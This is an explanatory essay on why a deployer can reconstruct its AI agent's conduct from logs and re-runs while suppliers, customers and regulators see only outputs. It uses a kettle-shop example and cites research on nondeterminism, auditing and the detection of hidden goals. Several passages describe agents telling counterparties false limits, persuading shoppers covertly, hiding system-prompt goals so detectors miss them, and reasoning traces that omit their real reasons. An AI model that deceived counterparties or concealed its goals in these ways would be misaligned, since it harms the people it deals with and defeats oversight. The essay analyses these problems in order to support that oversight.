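# The unequal cost of monitoring AI agents for deployers and outsiders

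## Who can see what when an AI agent acts

An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model to act on someone's behalf, for example by setting prices, placing orders or making offers. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) defines agents by their ability to plan and carry out complex tasks with limited human involvement. OpenAI released its first agent, Operator, in January 2025. It ordered groceries and booked flights through a web browser.

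A firm that deploys an AI agent knows a good deal about why the agent acted as it did, because the firm wrote the instructions, keeps the records, and can often run the same task again. Everyone else who deals with the agent sees only a price or a message. This difference matters because some legal rules depend on why someone acted as well as on the result. If two shops both charge $40 for a kettle, they have normally done nothing unlawful if each chose the price alone, but they have probably broken antitrust law, which protects competition, if they agreed on it. Similarly, a buyer may walk away from a bad deal, but one who never meant to make a deal and kept negotiating only to tie up the seller may have breached a duty of good faith, at least in legal systems that recognise one.

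### The parties and the parts

For example, an online kitchenware shop might use one agent to set the prices on its website and bargain with its suppliers. (Kolt uses a similar example of an agent running an online retail business, and another in which a customer's agent haggles with a seller's agent.) The shop is the deployer, the firm that instructs the agent and puts it to work. The developer is the company that trains the underlying model and usually hosts it. A supplier negotiating with the agent is the counterparty. The regulator is a competition authority. An outsider is anyone the agent affects who does not run it, including the supplier, the authority, rival shops and customers.

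The agent has no separate standing in law. Kolt reports an apparent consensus that an AI agent cannot be an agent in the legal sense, and cites the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American common law, which classes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". The *Restatement* limits this classification to the present, and some scholars dispute it. While the classification holds, an offer from the shop's agent is the shop's offer, and a dispute about reasons will turn fairly quickly to what the shop told the agent to do and what the shop knew.

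Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, describe how developers build these systems in layers. The first layer is a language model, which consists of hundreds of billions of numbers called weights. The developer adjusts the weights until the model predicts the next word of a text well, then trains it further to change which outputs it tends to produce. One common method trains the model to give answers that human evaluators would score highly, and another trains it to follow written principles. The developer then adds filters and a system prompt, a standing text of instructions that accompanies whatever the user types and that outsiders generally cannot read.

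An agent also needs tools, which connect the model to the shop's stock database, website and email account, and memory, which holds notes from earlier tasks. Many models also write a reasoning trace, a text that comes before the answer or action and may not state the model's real reasons. The log stores the inputs, outputs, tool calls and settings of each run. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) divides the whole loop into eight layers, from source data to the feedback that an action produces, and separates the model's output, the agent's decision and the agent's action. The distinction matters because "Offer $18" is only text until a tool sends the email, and a record of the email alone leaves out everything that came before it.

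Suppose the shop's instructions set a target of $17 per kettle and a ceiling of $22, and tell the agent never to reveal the ceiling. The agent checks the stock database and finds that kettles are running low. Its memory contains a note that this supplier gave way on price last spring. The model writes a paragraph of reasoning, and the agent then emails the supplier an offer for 400 kettles at $18 each, adding that this is the most the shop can pay. That last statement is false, since the shop's reservation price, the worst price at which it would still make the deal, is $22. With no court order and no special agreement in place, the parties' views of this one email look roughly like this:

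| | Developer | Shop | Supplier | Competition authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Holds them | No, unless the weights are public | No | No |
| Instructions, including the $22 ceiling | Can often see them on its servers | Wrote them | No | No |
| Memory and stock figures | The parts that reach the model | Yes | No | No |
| Reasoning trace | Yes, if it hosts the model | Often, in full or in summary | No | No |
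| Log of the run | The part on its own servers | Yes | No | No |
| The email | As text from the model | Yes | Yes | Only if someone passes it on |

If a shop runs a model on its own machines, the developer can't see most of what these rows list. Some outsiders can do more than read the messages they receive; for instance, they can send the agent test questions. The developer can also see more than either side of a bargain. Kolt raises the case of one company that develops and operates both the buyer's agent and the seller's, and such a company could have both reservation prices on its servers.

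Prices are more public than emails. Suppose a rival shop raises the price of a kettle from $36 to $40, and the agent does the same an hour later. The rival, the customers and the authority can all see the agent's change, but not whether the shop told the agent to match the rival's price increases or only to maximise profit.

The shop that deploys the agent can't see everything either. It has records of what the model wrote, but they don't show how the weights produced that output. Hadfield and Koh write that agents pursue objectives, yet "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing". Kolt treats what an agent "knows", and whether it reports that accurately, as an open scientific question.

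### Agency costs

Economists have a well-developed theory of the shop's side of this problem. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, studied contracts in which one party, the principal, engages another, the agent, and hands over some authority to decide. If each looks after their own interests, the agent will not always choose what is best for the principal. Jensen and Meckling defined the agency costs that result as a sum:

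agency costs = monitoring + bonding + residual loss

Monitoring is what the principal spends to control the agent's behavior. Jensen and Meckling use the word broadly to include budgets, pay policies and operating rules as well as observation, so the shop's $22 ceiling counts as monitoring, as does reading the log. Bonding is what the agent spends to guarantee good conduct, or to ensure that the principal is compensated for bad conduct. Software has no money of its own to pledge, so the nearest equivalent is probably a guarantee from the developer. Residual loss is the monetary value of the bad decisions that remain despite monitoring and bonding.

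For example, if the shop pays someone $500 a month to review the agent's deals, the developer spends $100 on a guarantee, and the deals the agent still gets wrong cost the shop $400, agency costs total $1,000 a month. The shop will pay for more review only as long as each extra dollar saves more than a dollar in losses from bad deals.

Kolt applies this theory to AI agents and finds that they are hard for a principal to monitor and discipline. Agents may act too fast and on too large a scale for people to follow, and they may take on tasks, such as running a business, where good performance is hard to measure. A principal can use other AI systems to monitor the agent, but those systems have the same weaknesses. Pay and penalties, the usual remedies for a disloyal employee, have no obvious effect on software that does not value money.

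Solving the principal's problem of watching its agent doesn't necessarily help anyone else watch it. Jensen and Meckling's residual loss includes only what the *principal* loses. If the false statement in the email gets the shop its kettles at $18 when the supplier could have held out for $22, the shop is $1,600 better off. If the shop's agent and the rival's agent settle into keeping kettles at $40, the shop gains again. By this measure the agent has done well in both cases, and a shop that finds either episode in its log has a reason to keep quiet about it. Kolt raises a similar concern about AI design, that an agent that reliably serves one user may harm other people in doing so.

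Jensen and Meckling use "outsider" in a different sense, for investors who take no part in running the firm, and in their theory those investors are principals. They note that monitoring problems also arise in a firm's contracts with suppliers, customers and creditors, but leave the details to other work. They offer their theory as an explanation of why firms voluntarily give accounts to lenders and shareholders and hire independent auditors to vouch for those accounts. Someone with a contract and enough bargaining power can make disclosure a condition of the deal. A large kettle supplier might manage that, but a customer buying one kettle could not, and the competition authority has no contract with the shop.

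### Observable and verifiable

In contract theory, a fact is observable if the parties to a deal can see it, and verifiable if they can also prove it to a court or another third party. Rubinstein and Wolinsky believed that Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart first drew this distinction in 1986. Suppose the shop's owner and the supplier agree by telephone that the shop will get its kettles ahead of other customers in December, and nobody records the call. Both know what the supplier promised, but neither can prove it.

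Hart (2017), in *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, describes a power plant that buys coal from the mine next door. Both firms know what the coal costs to produce, but a court cannot check, so a contract that ties the price to the cost looks unenforceable. Hart then describes a solution that the economists Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole pointed out. Suppose the true cost is $40 a ton and the mine's manager announces $60. The power plant can accept that figure or challenge it with $40. If it challenges, the manager pays a large fine to a third party and is then asked to supply coal at $50, halfway between the two figures. She agrees because she makes money at that price, which exposes the lie, and the fine goes to the plant. If the true cost were $60, she would refuse because she would lose money, and the plant would have to pay a fine for its false challenge. A manager who can foresee all this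 tells the truth at the start.

In theory, two parties who both know a fact can design a contract that reveals it. Eighteen years after Maskin and Tirole published the idea, Hart knew of no real contract that did so, and he concluded that people are not as rational as the theory assumes. AI agents raise a more basic problem, because one party may not know the fact. The scheme works only because the power plant already knows the true cost and can tell when to challenge, whereas the kettle supplier does not know the shop's ceiling. The supplier can observe the email and, by keeping a copy, can probably verify it, but it cannot observe the instructions behind the email.

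The textbook pair of terms does not quite fit the shop's log. The supplier cannot see the log, but a court could order the shop to produce it and, if there were grounds to trust it, learn what the instructions were. Whether a hidden instruction can be proved therefore depends on who may demand the records and how anyone would know they are genuine.

### The argument

The case that this imbalance weakens antitrust law and good-faith bargaining has four premises and a conclusion:

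1. Deployers can reconstruct an agent's conduct cheaply, from their records and by running the agent again, though a re-run may not match the original exactly.
2. Outsiders see only the agent's outputs, such as its prices, offers and messages, unless someone grants them more access.
3. Those outputs rarely reveal the instructions, the training or the reasons behind them.
4. Antitrust law and duties of good faith depend on those hidden facts.
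5. So these mechanisms weaken as agents take over pricing and bargaining.

This section begins with what deployers can do because the argument is that the evidence exists and one side holds it. If the shop knew as little as the supplier and the authority, nobody would have the evidence. A shop that can cheaply find out what its instructions lead to can try several wordings, keep the one that earns the most, and decide later which records to show.

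The argument depends on outsiders seeing only outputs and on outputs rarely revealing the reasons behind them. Quite different instructions could lead to the same $40 kettle or the same $18 offer. If outputs usually revealed the reasons, seeing only outputs would limit outsiders much less. People often infer each other's habits from behaviour, and an authority with a year of kettle prices might be able to infer the rule that produced them.

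The premise about the law describes current rules, which a legislature could change. A cap on the price of kettles, for example, would apply to the shop whatever it had told its agent. But to enforce a ban on price-fixing agreements, someone has to show that there was an agreement, and to enforce a duty to negotiate honestly, someone has to show what the negotiator knew or intended.

Suppliers have never been able to read the private instructions given to a human buyer, yet antitrust law and good faith have still operated. If agents make things worse, one possible reason is the loss of a witness, since a court can question a human buyer under oath, and a buyer who leaves the firm may talk. Another is that ignorance used to be more evenly shared. A manager who sends an employee to negotiate cannot replay the employee's week, whereas a company that deploys an agent can read its log. However,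 a manager can give an employee an improper order in person and leave no record, while an agent's instructions usually exist as stored text.

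## What a deployer can reconstruct from its own records

Suppose the supplier learns that the kitchenware shop could have paid $22 a kettle, and complains about the email in which the shop's agent called $18 the most it could pay. The shop's owner wants to know why the agent wrote that. According to the first premise of the argument, she can find out with little effort. She can read the log, or run the agent again from the same inputs to see whether it repeats the statement. She can also rerun it with one change, such as removing the order to keep the ceiling secret, and see whether the statement disappears.

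A deployer can learn from the log what the agent did on a given occasion. She can re-run the agent in the same situation to find out how often it does the same thing, and she can change one instruction or fact in a counterfactual re-run to find out how much difference it makes.

### What the shop has to store

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, list the layers of an agent at which two runs can come apart, from the model's settings to live databases. For the shop, their list leads to roughly these requirements:

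| | To read the run | To re-execute it | To re-run it with a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and messages | Full text | Full text | Full text, which the shop then edits |
| Model | Name and version | The same version, still working | The same version, unless the model is the change |
| Sampling settings and random seed | Helpful | Needed for an exact match | Helpful, since the shop compares many runs |
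| Tool responses, such as stock figures | What the tools returned | The same responses, fed back to the agent | The same, plus answers to questions the agent did not ask before |
| Memory | The notes the agent read | A copy from the start of the run | A copy from the point of the change |

A deployer can use software to rebuild an agent's run from its log. In *The Log is the Agent*, Nakajima (2026) describes his own system for this, ActiveGraph. It stores each response from a model or tool under a code computed from the full request. When the owner replays the run, ActiveGraph looks up the recorded responses instead of calling the model again. The replay is therefore exact, but it can't show whether the agent would make the same statement if it ran again.

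To test why the agent acted as it did last Tuesday, the shop has to recreate the conditions the agent faced. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) distinguishes a live rerun, in which the agent calls its tools again, from a controlled replay, in which the tester supplies frozen responses. In a live rerun, the agent may find plenty of kettles in today's stock database and bargain harder, so the owner will learn little about last Tuesday. Frozen stock figures solve this problem, but the saved responses won't cover anything new the agent asks. The shop also has to disconnect the email tool, or the supplier will receive a new offer with every test.

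Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, sets out five changes a tester can make at a chosen step. In the shop's case, the owner could:

- draw the decision again with nothing changed
- force a different action, such as an offer of $20
- replace a tool's response, so that stock looks plentiful
- edit the history, for example by deleting the note that this supplier gave way last spring
- swap the model from that step onwards

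A model's choices involve chance, so one run proves little. Shah therefore compares distributions of outcomes. Suppose the false statement appears in 70 of 100 runs with the secrecy instruction and in 10 of 100 without it. The difference is 60 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 11 points at the usual 95% confidence level. The owner would have good evidence that the instruction matters.

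Deciding *which step* went wrong is harder. If the owner redraws an early decision, every later decision changes too, so a harmless early step can appear to have caused the failure. Shah's rule is to pick the latest step at which a new draw still changes the outcome. He has checked the rule on artificial examples with a known cause, and he leaves out tools with real side effects. Even complete records can't show how the supplier would have replied to a different offer, so the shop has to guess.

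Reading the transcript may not show a deployer why an agent failed. Shah reports that language models asked to pick the decisive step from a transcript were right only about 14% of the time on Who&When, a 2025 test. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that a reader of transcripts cannot tell a cause from something that merely accompanied it. They cite an experiment that changed only whether a wrong claim appeared to come from the model itself or from an outside source, such as a user or tool. This shifted the rate at which models corrected the claim by between 23 and 93 percentage points, an effect few readers would have guessed from the text.

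The shop can choose what memory an agent starts with in each re-run, and researchers who study collusion have reset pricing agents in this way. If the shop instead asked a human buyer why she told the supplier that $18 was the limit, she might answer honestly, misremember or protect herself, and if it asked again, she would remember the first interview.

### Why the same inputs can give different outputs

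A re-execution may still fail to match the original, even when the shop has stored everything in the table. One reason is deliberate. A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. It gives each possible next token a score z, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of token is. Hydari and Iqbal give an example with four candidate tokens that score 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The highest-scoring token has a probability of 64% at a temperature of 1 and 87% at 0.5. The software then picks a token with a pseudo-random number, generated by an algorithm that produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same seed. With the same seed, model, text and arithmetic, the output is the same. At a temperature of zero, the software normally takes the highest-scoring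 token without using a random number.

In practice, even temperature zero doesn't guarantee the same output, because the order of addition can vary between runs. Computers round numbers, so that order can change the result: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traced most of the variation to how servers group requests from different customers into batches. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, and it affects the order of addition. If two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny difference can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the text then diverges.

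The lab gave one model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the lab rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 responses were identical.

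*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) sends every request alone to rule out the effects of batching, and finds that caching, the reuse of stored work from an earlier request, can also change the answer. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* finds that the number and type of processors can change it too, and that the problem is especially pronounced in models that write long reasoning traces.

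The best recent measurements of hosted models, which run on someone else's servers, come from work on medical device documents. In *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, Suzuki (2026) asked models whether documents met particular requirements. He tested 14 deployments, meaning a model reached through a particular service, in October 2026. Each received the same 70 prompts five times a day for two days, and 12 of the 14 changed their verdict on at least one prompt between identical requests. Through OpenAI's own service, GPT-6 Astra changed its verdict on six of the 70 prompts within a day and its exact wording on all 70. The passages that models quoted as evidence generally changed more often than the verdicts. One Gemini model gave the same verdicts all day, then changed one or two of them the next day under the same model name, so a one-day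 test would have missed the change.

Agents make many calls in a row, so their re-runs have more chances to diverge. Khatchadourian gave Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, 50 invented data problems and ran each three times. It reached the same decision in all three runs on 84% of the problems, but used the same sequence of tools on only 26%. If the shop's agent behaved like that, it might offer $18 every time but check its memory first in one run and the stock database first in another. A re-run would then be a poor guide to the steps the agent took in the original run.

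A deployer that runs the model on its own machines can reproduce outputs much more reliably. Suzuki served a model with public weights, using a fix like the one Thinking Machines Lab proposed, and all 700 outputs over two days were identical. Pakhomov and Nijkamp repeated 34 calls exactly on a system they controlled and all 34 matched, but none of four matched on a hosted service. Four calls is a very small sample, though Suzuki's results are consistent with this difference.

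Even then, a snapshot can leave something out. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved a simulated agent environment at 24 points and continued from each. The simulation used no language model, and its tools failed at random, either 5% or 20% of the time. The restored copies were identical to the saved ones, yet they diverged from the original run at nine of the 24 points with the lower failure rate and at 20 with the higher, because the snapshots did not record the program's position in its sequence of random numbers. Five copies made from the same snapshot always agreed, so a tester who compared only copies would have missed the problem. Once the snapshots included that position, all 24 continuations matched the original run. The task's final result was the same in every run, which suggests that some failures of exact replay don't matter much.

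Making answers exactly repeatable slows a model down. The early version from Thinking Machines Lab took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26, or 62% longer. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% for SGLang, a program for serving models, and Suzuki measured 18% in his test. A hosted service has less reason to accept the slowdown. In one test in *LLM-42* (2026), throughput fell by 56% when a single request in a batch needed a repeatable answer, because every other request in the batch had to use the slower method. Suzuki's fix also worked on only one type of processor at a time, and 34 of 776 verdicts changed on another type.

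So the premise is false if it means that any deployer can reproduce any run exactly. But for most of the shop's questions, it is enough to know how often each result occurs. An owner choosing between two sets of instructions needs to know what each tends to produce, and 100 varied runs show that better than one exact copy. Variation matters more when the dispute is about a single email. The shop could tell the supplier, or a court, that the false statement was a fluke. That excuse is weak if the statement appears in 70 of 100 re-runs, but only someone who can run the agent can find that out.

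### The developer's part

A shop that rents its model can re-execute a run only while the developer keeps the model available. Suzuki notes that providers retire hosted versions on a few months' notice, whereas European rules require manufacturers to keep the technical documents for medical devices for at least ten years. *Specification Before Generation* (2026) tested five models in September 2026. One host withdrew a planned model before the test began, and OpenAI replaced another on the day of the run. Antitrust cases often take years, so by the time anyone asks about the kettle email, the shop may have the log but no access to the model. If the shop uses an open-weight model, it can archive the weights and the software, though it may still need the same type of processor to reproduce the run exactly.

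A deployer's records of its own settings may also be wrong. According to DeepSeek's documentation, quoted in *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), setting a temperature on its reasoning model causes no error and has no effect. Khatchadourian's logs recorded a temperature of zero for the Claude models, but the requests had never included a temperature. The service used to reach a model also matters. In Suzuki's test, Claude Haiku 4.5's output varied on 31 of 70 prompts through Anthropic's service and on two through Amazon's.

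Developers may also withhold the raw reasoning trace and give customers a summary or nothing. The developer then has evidence about the shop's agent that the shop lacks. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, observe that the principal (the party the agent acts for) usually does not see the trace, and that an agent's explanation of its decision is typically composed after the fact.

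It is unclear how much the full trace would help. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* with a form of counterfactual re-run, asking models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint in the prompt. They then looked at the cases where the hint had changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning trace in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models date from early 2025, so the figures may not hold for current ones. Still, an owner who finds no mention of the secrecy instruction in the trace can't rule out that it played a part. OpenAI has its own models' weights and traces, but said in October 2026 that it had no satisfying explanation for some of its agents' conduct.

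### Records that could support an audit

Knowing privately what happened is one thing, and having records that would satisfy an auditor is another. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, set out five conditions that a record must meet before anyone can reach a defensible verdict on an agent's conduct. Applied to the shop, they are:

1. Action recoverability: the log shows what the agent did in enough detail to reconstruct it. "Sent email" is no use without the text.
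2. Lifecycle coverage: it shows the surrounding events, such as a first draft that a filter blocked, a second attempt and a manager's approval.
3. Policy checkability: it contains the facts needed to decide whether the agent broke a given rule.
4. Responsibility attribution: it traces the action back through any other agents and tools to the person who started the task.
5. Evidence integrity: nobody can alter the record unnoticed. The weakest logs have no protection at all, and the strongest carry digital signatures that a third party can check.

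On the third condition, Nian and colleagues prove that if a rule depends on a field that none of the relevant records contain, nobody can decide from the log whether the agent complied, however many events the log holds. Suppose the shop requires a manager to approve any order above $5,000. The agent's offer for 400 kettles at $18 each comes to $7,200, so it needs approval. If the log records orders but not approvals, nobody can tell from it whether a manager approved this one.

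Keeping such records need not slow the agent down much. Nian and colleagues describe Aegis, a program that checks each tool call before it runs and writes a signed record. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, while a model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to respond. But the evidence comes from their own tools, and they have not yet carried out a complete audit of a working system. Their method also covers only rules that a machine can check, so a log can record whether the manager approved an order but not whether the shop ever meant to make a deal.

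Unless a law requires otherwise, the shop decides which fields to keep, and it may have a good reason to leave some out. The software in *Chronicle* (2026) removes sensitive values before saving anything, because a recording copies prompts and tool inputs and may contain secrets or personal data. The shop could reasonably treat its price ceiling as a secret, but removing the ceiling from its logs would also remove the evidence that the email was false.

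### The cost of looking

Holding records doesn't help a deployer that lacks the resources to examine them. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) make this point in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, using the example of a bank whose agents sign up thousands of clients a day. They argue that logging every model and tool call is impractical at that volume and that the data is spread across companies that don't share it. Automated checks require extra computing, and people then have to review whatever the checks flag. In computer security, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day, 71% of staff in monitoring centres report burnout.

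For one shop the sums look different. Suzuki's tests cost $1,291 at October 2026 list prices and involved at least 9,800 requests, or about 13 cents each. That is an average over cheap and expensive models, and most of the prompts were long, between 12,000 and 119,000 characters. *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (2026) describes a public collection of 10,056 agent sessions with 241,674 model calls, which comes to about 24 calls a session. Suppose the shop's agent runs 20 sessions a day, a session log fits into one request, and a person paid $40 an hour needs a minute to read each call:

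| Task | Amount of work | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| An AI model reads each of the day's session logs once | 20 calls | $2.60 |
| The shop re-runs each of the day's sessions once | 480 calls | $62.40 |
| A person reads everything from the day | 8 hours | $320 |
| The shop re-runs one disputed session 200 times, half of them with an instruction changed | 4,800 calls | $624 |

The last figure assumes that every run starts from the beginning. Nakajima's system can branch from the middle of a run, so a change at step 150 of a 200-step run requires rerunning only the remaining steps. With the strongest models, the bill could be several times higher. The cost of human review could easily rise too, because a minute per call is quick for a careful reader.

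These numbers support the objection to having people read everything, which would take one employee's whole working day, but mostly not to having an AI do it. If the AI check flags one session in 20, a person can read that session in 24 minutes for $16. Srikumar and Nguyen recommend something similar, with close monitoring only where mistakes would do most harm. They report that Anthropic cut the computing overhead of one of its safety checks from 23% to about 1% by running a light test on all traffic and a heavier analysis only on the suspicious part. A light test will miss things, and an AI reader that works from transcripts has the weakness Shah describes, but it is good enough to find the emails that mention a maximum price. If one of those emails leads to a dispute, the shop can afford the 200 re-runs.

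## What can be inferred from an agent's behaviour alone

The kettle supplier can't do any of this. It has only the email with the $18 offer and perhaps a few older ones from the same agent. How much an outsider can infer from an agent's behaviour depends first on how much of it the outsider sees.

### Four levels of access

Auditors of AI systems usually distinguish three kinds of access. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a white-box investigator has the model's weights and training data, a grey-box investigator has the logs and system prompts but not the weights, and a black-box investigator has only inputs, outputs and other visible behaviour. The shop has grey-box access to its own agent. A regulator who arrives after an incident normally starts with black-box access and needs the cooperation of whoever holds the model to get more. Most current third-party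 evaluations are also black-box, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026).

But a customer who asks for one price and a researcher who sends 10,000 test questions both have black-box access, and the researcher will learn far more. For the kettle market it makes sense to split that category into three:

| Level of access | What the outsider sees | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Own dealings | The messages and prices in its own transactions | A customer or supplier |
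| Market-wide outputs | Every posted price, over months or years | A rival shop, or a competition authority |
| Queries at will | The agent's answers to questions the outsider chooses | A researcher |
| Inspection | Instructions, logs or weights | The shop and the developer, each in part; an authority only with legal powers or consent |

People can move between levels. A rival or an authority can pose as a customer and ask the agent for quotes. So although almost all outsiders without legal powers see only the agent's outputs, some of them can choose which outputs to see.

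### One refusal, several explanations

Suppose a café owner asks the shop's agent for ten kettles at $36 each, and the agent refuses to go below $40. There are at least four possible reasons. Rent, delivery and returns may bring the shop's full cost per kettle to $37. The agent's instructions may set a minimum price of $40. The agent may be cautious about large orders because of its instructions or the model's training. Or it may be copying the rival shop's price of $40.

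The café owner sees the same refusal in every case. The explanations come apart only when something changes:

| Reason for the refusal | The shop's costs fall by $5 | The rival cuts its price to $36 | Someone asks for a single kettle at $36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High costs | Agrees | Refuses | Refuses |
| Hard floor | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| Caution about large orders | Refuses | Refuses | Agrees |
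| Imitation of the rival | Refuses | Agrees | Refuses |

The café owner can test the agent only with the single kettle. The rival can cut its own price and watch how the agent responds, though this costs it money. Nobody outside the shop controls the shop's costs, but an authority with several years of prices may find a month when wholesale prices fell and see how the agent responded. Even then, an agent that follows the rival's price because the two owners agreed on it could behave exactly like one that does so on its own, and antitrust law treats the two cases very differently.

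Computer scientists study a general form of this problem called inverse reinforcement learning, which means working out an agent's objective from its actions. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that infinitely many objectives may fit the same behaviour in a fixed environment. One is indifference, since an agent that values all outcomes equally could do anything. Experiments in new environments can remove some of the ambiguity, as the changes in the table do. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that any such inference requires an assumption about how the agent turns its objective into actions. If the shop's agent sometimes bargains badly, its refusal may be a mistake and therefore weak evidence of its instructions.

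More data of the same kind may not help an observer predict what an agent will do when conditions change. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. An observer knows how often each treatment works and how the results vary with blood pressure. Overall, treatment A works for 60% of patients and treatment B for 40%. Then every patient is also given a drug that fixes their blood pressure at one level. The paper constructs two internal models of the disease that fit the old observations exactly. Under one, A will now work for 80% of patients and B for 20%, so the AI would choose A. Under the other, A will work for 40% and B for 80%, so it would choose B. Even with a million records from before the change, the observer couldn't tell which treatment the AI will choose.

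They also prove when an observer *can* rule a choice out. Roughly, this is easier if the new situation was common in the old data. If the rival has often charged $36, the authority can probably predict what the shop's agent will do when it happens again. If the rival has never gone below $39, the authority is mostly guessing how the agent would respond to $36.

### How many dealings it takes

The supplier wants to know whether the shop told its agent to bluff, which is a narrower question than what the agent's instructions are. Suppose an agent with no such instruction still misstates a fact in 5% of its dealings, because models make mistakes, and an agent told to bluff does so in 10%. The supplier can count misstatements and accuse the shop if there are too many. It wants no more than a 5% chance of accusing an honest shop and an 80% chance of catching a bluffing one.

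Engineers have the same problem when they check whether a production line has started to make more faulty parts. The formula they use, from NIST's *Sample sizes required* (NIST is the American standards agency), gives the number of dealings n:

n = [ (z₁₋α √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₁₋β √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀) ]²

Here p₀ is the honest agent's error rate of 0.05 and p₁ is the bluffing agent's rate of 0.10. The two z values come from the normal distribution. They are 1.645 for a 5% false-alarm rate and 0.842 for 80% power, the chance of catching a real bluffer. So:

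n = [ (1.645 × 0.218 + 0.842 × 0.300) / 0.05 ]² ≈ 149.4

The supplier needs about 150 dealings, or 170 with a correction that NIST recommends because misstatements come in whole numbers. In 150 dealings, an honest agent would misstate a fact 7.5 times on average and a bluffing agent 15 times, and the supplier would accuse the agent of bluffing at about 12 misstatements. If the supplier updated its count after every dealing and stopped as soon as the evidence was strong enough, it would need between 80 and 95 dealings on average. At one deal a week, that would still take more than a year and a half, whereas the shop's owner can settle the question by reading one line of the agent's instructions.

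A supplier that deals with the agent only once learns little. Suppose it starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the shop told its agent to bluff. If it catches no misstatement, which will happen more than nine times in ten, its estimate falls to 49%. If it catches one, its estimate rises to 67%, which justifies suspicion but would hardly support a lawsuit. If it accuses every shop whose agent misstates a fact in a single dealing, it will catch only one bluffer in ten.

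An outsider would need about 22 dealings to detect an agent that misstates facts in 20% of them, and over 3,000 to detect one that does so in 6%. So outsiders can catch frequent dishonesty fairly easily, but a deployer that wants to avoid detection can keep its agent's misstatements rare.

The calculation also assumes that the supplier learns the truth each time. It can eventually check a claim about stock or delivery dates, but it can't check the claim about $18 without seeing the shop's ceiling. More emails won't help if it can't tell whether any of them are true. The dealings must be independent and come from an agent with the same instructions throughout. If the shop rewrites those instructions every quarter, the supplier has to restart its count each time.

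Suppliers could pool their records, and 150 suppliers who had each dealt with the agent once would have enough evidence between them. An authority could pool complaints, but people mostly complain when they think someone has lied to them, so complaints alone would make an honest agent look worse than it is. The authority would also need a sample of ordinary dealings.

### Clues in the wording

So far, we have classed each dealing only as a truth or a misstatement. Real messages contain much more, and their wording might reveal an instruction the agent was given.

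Most people don't notice when an AI shopping agent steers them toward sponsored products. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) had 2,012 regular readers choose an e-book through either a search page or an AI shopping agent. The researchers had secretly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. When they told the agent to persuade people to choose these books, 61% of its users chose one, compared with 22% of people using the search page. Only 22% of these agent users noticed any steering. When the researchers also told the agent to hide what it was doing, 41% of its users chose a sponsored book and 15% noticed any steering.

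Someone who could see all the purchases would do much better. Shoppers choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time, so by the formula above, about 27 purchases would be enough to tell the hidden persuasion from chance. But this observer would have to know which books were sponsored, and a real shop would keep that hidden too.

Software can also look for traces of instructions in an agent's wording. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) first asked 15 models to choose between two options in everyday situations, such as a $420 airline refund or a $150 travel voucher. They then used the system prompt to tell each model to get the customer to take the option it had not recommended. They collected 619,600 replies, some with this hidden goal and some without. The nine open-source models pushed that option in 54% of replies with the goal, but also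 in 14% of replies without it.

Jiang and colleagues then gave detectors only the replies that pushed the option, and tested whether they could tell which came from an assistant with a goal. They scored the detectors by how often they would rank a random reply with a goal above a random reply without one, so 50% is no better than guessing. These detectors had learned from replies where the system prompt stated the goal but didn't tell the model to hide it:

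| Replies in the test | Open-source models | Closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Goal stated, no order to hide it | 95% | 94% |
| Order to hide the goal and sound neutral | 61% | 53% |

After one extra sentence in the system prompt had removed most of the evidence, two people who labelled 50 of the replies with hidden goals were right 56% and 66% of the time.

The premise that outputs rarely reveal the reasons therefore holds mainly when the shop tries to hide them. It also depends on how well prepared the outsider is. When Jiang and colleagues included hidden goals in the detectors' training examples, the score on closed models rose from 53% to 84%. A regulator could build such a detector with open-source models and no help from the shop, but it would then face shops that hide their goals in other ways. Leaving a style of hiding out of the training lowered the detectors' scores by 14 to 20 percentage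 points. The tests used single replies about a choice between two options, and a long negotiation might reveal more.

### What questions can establish

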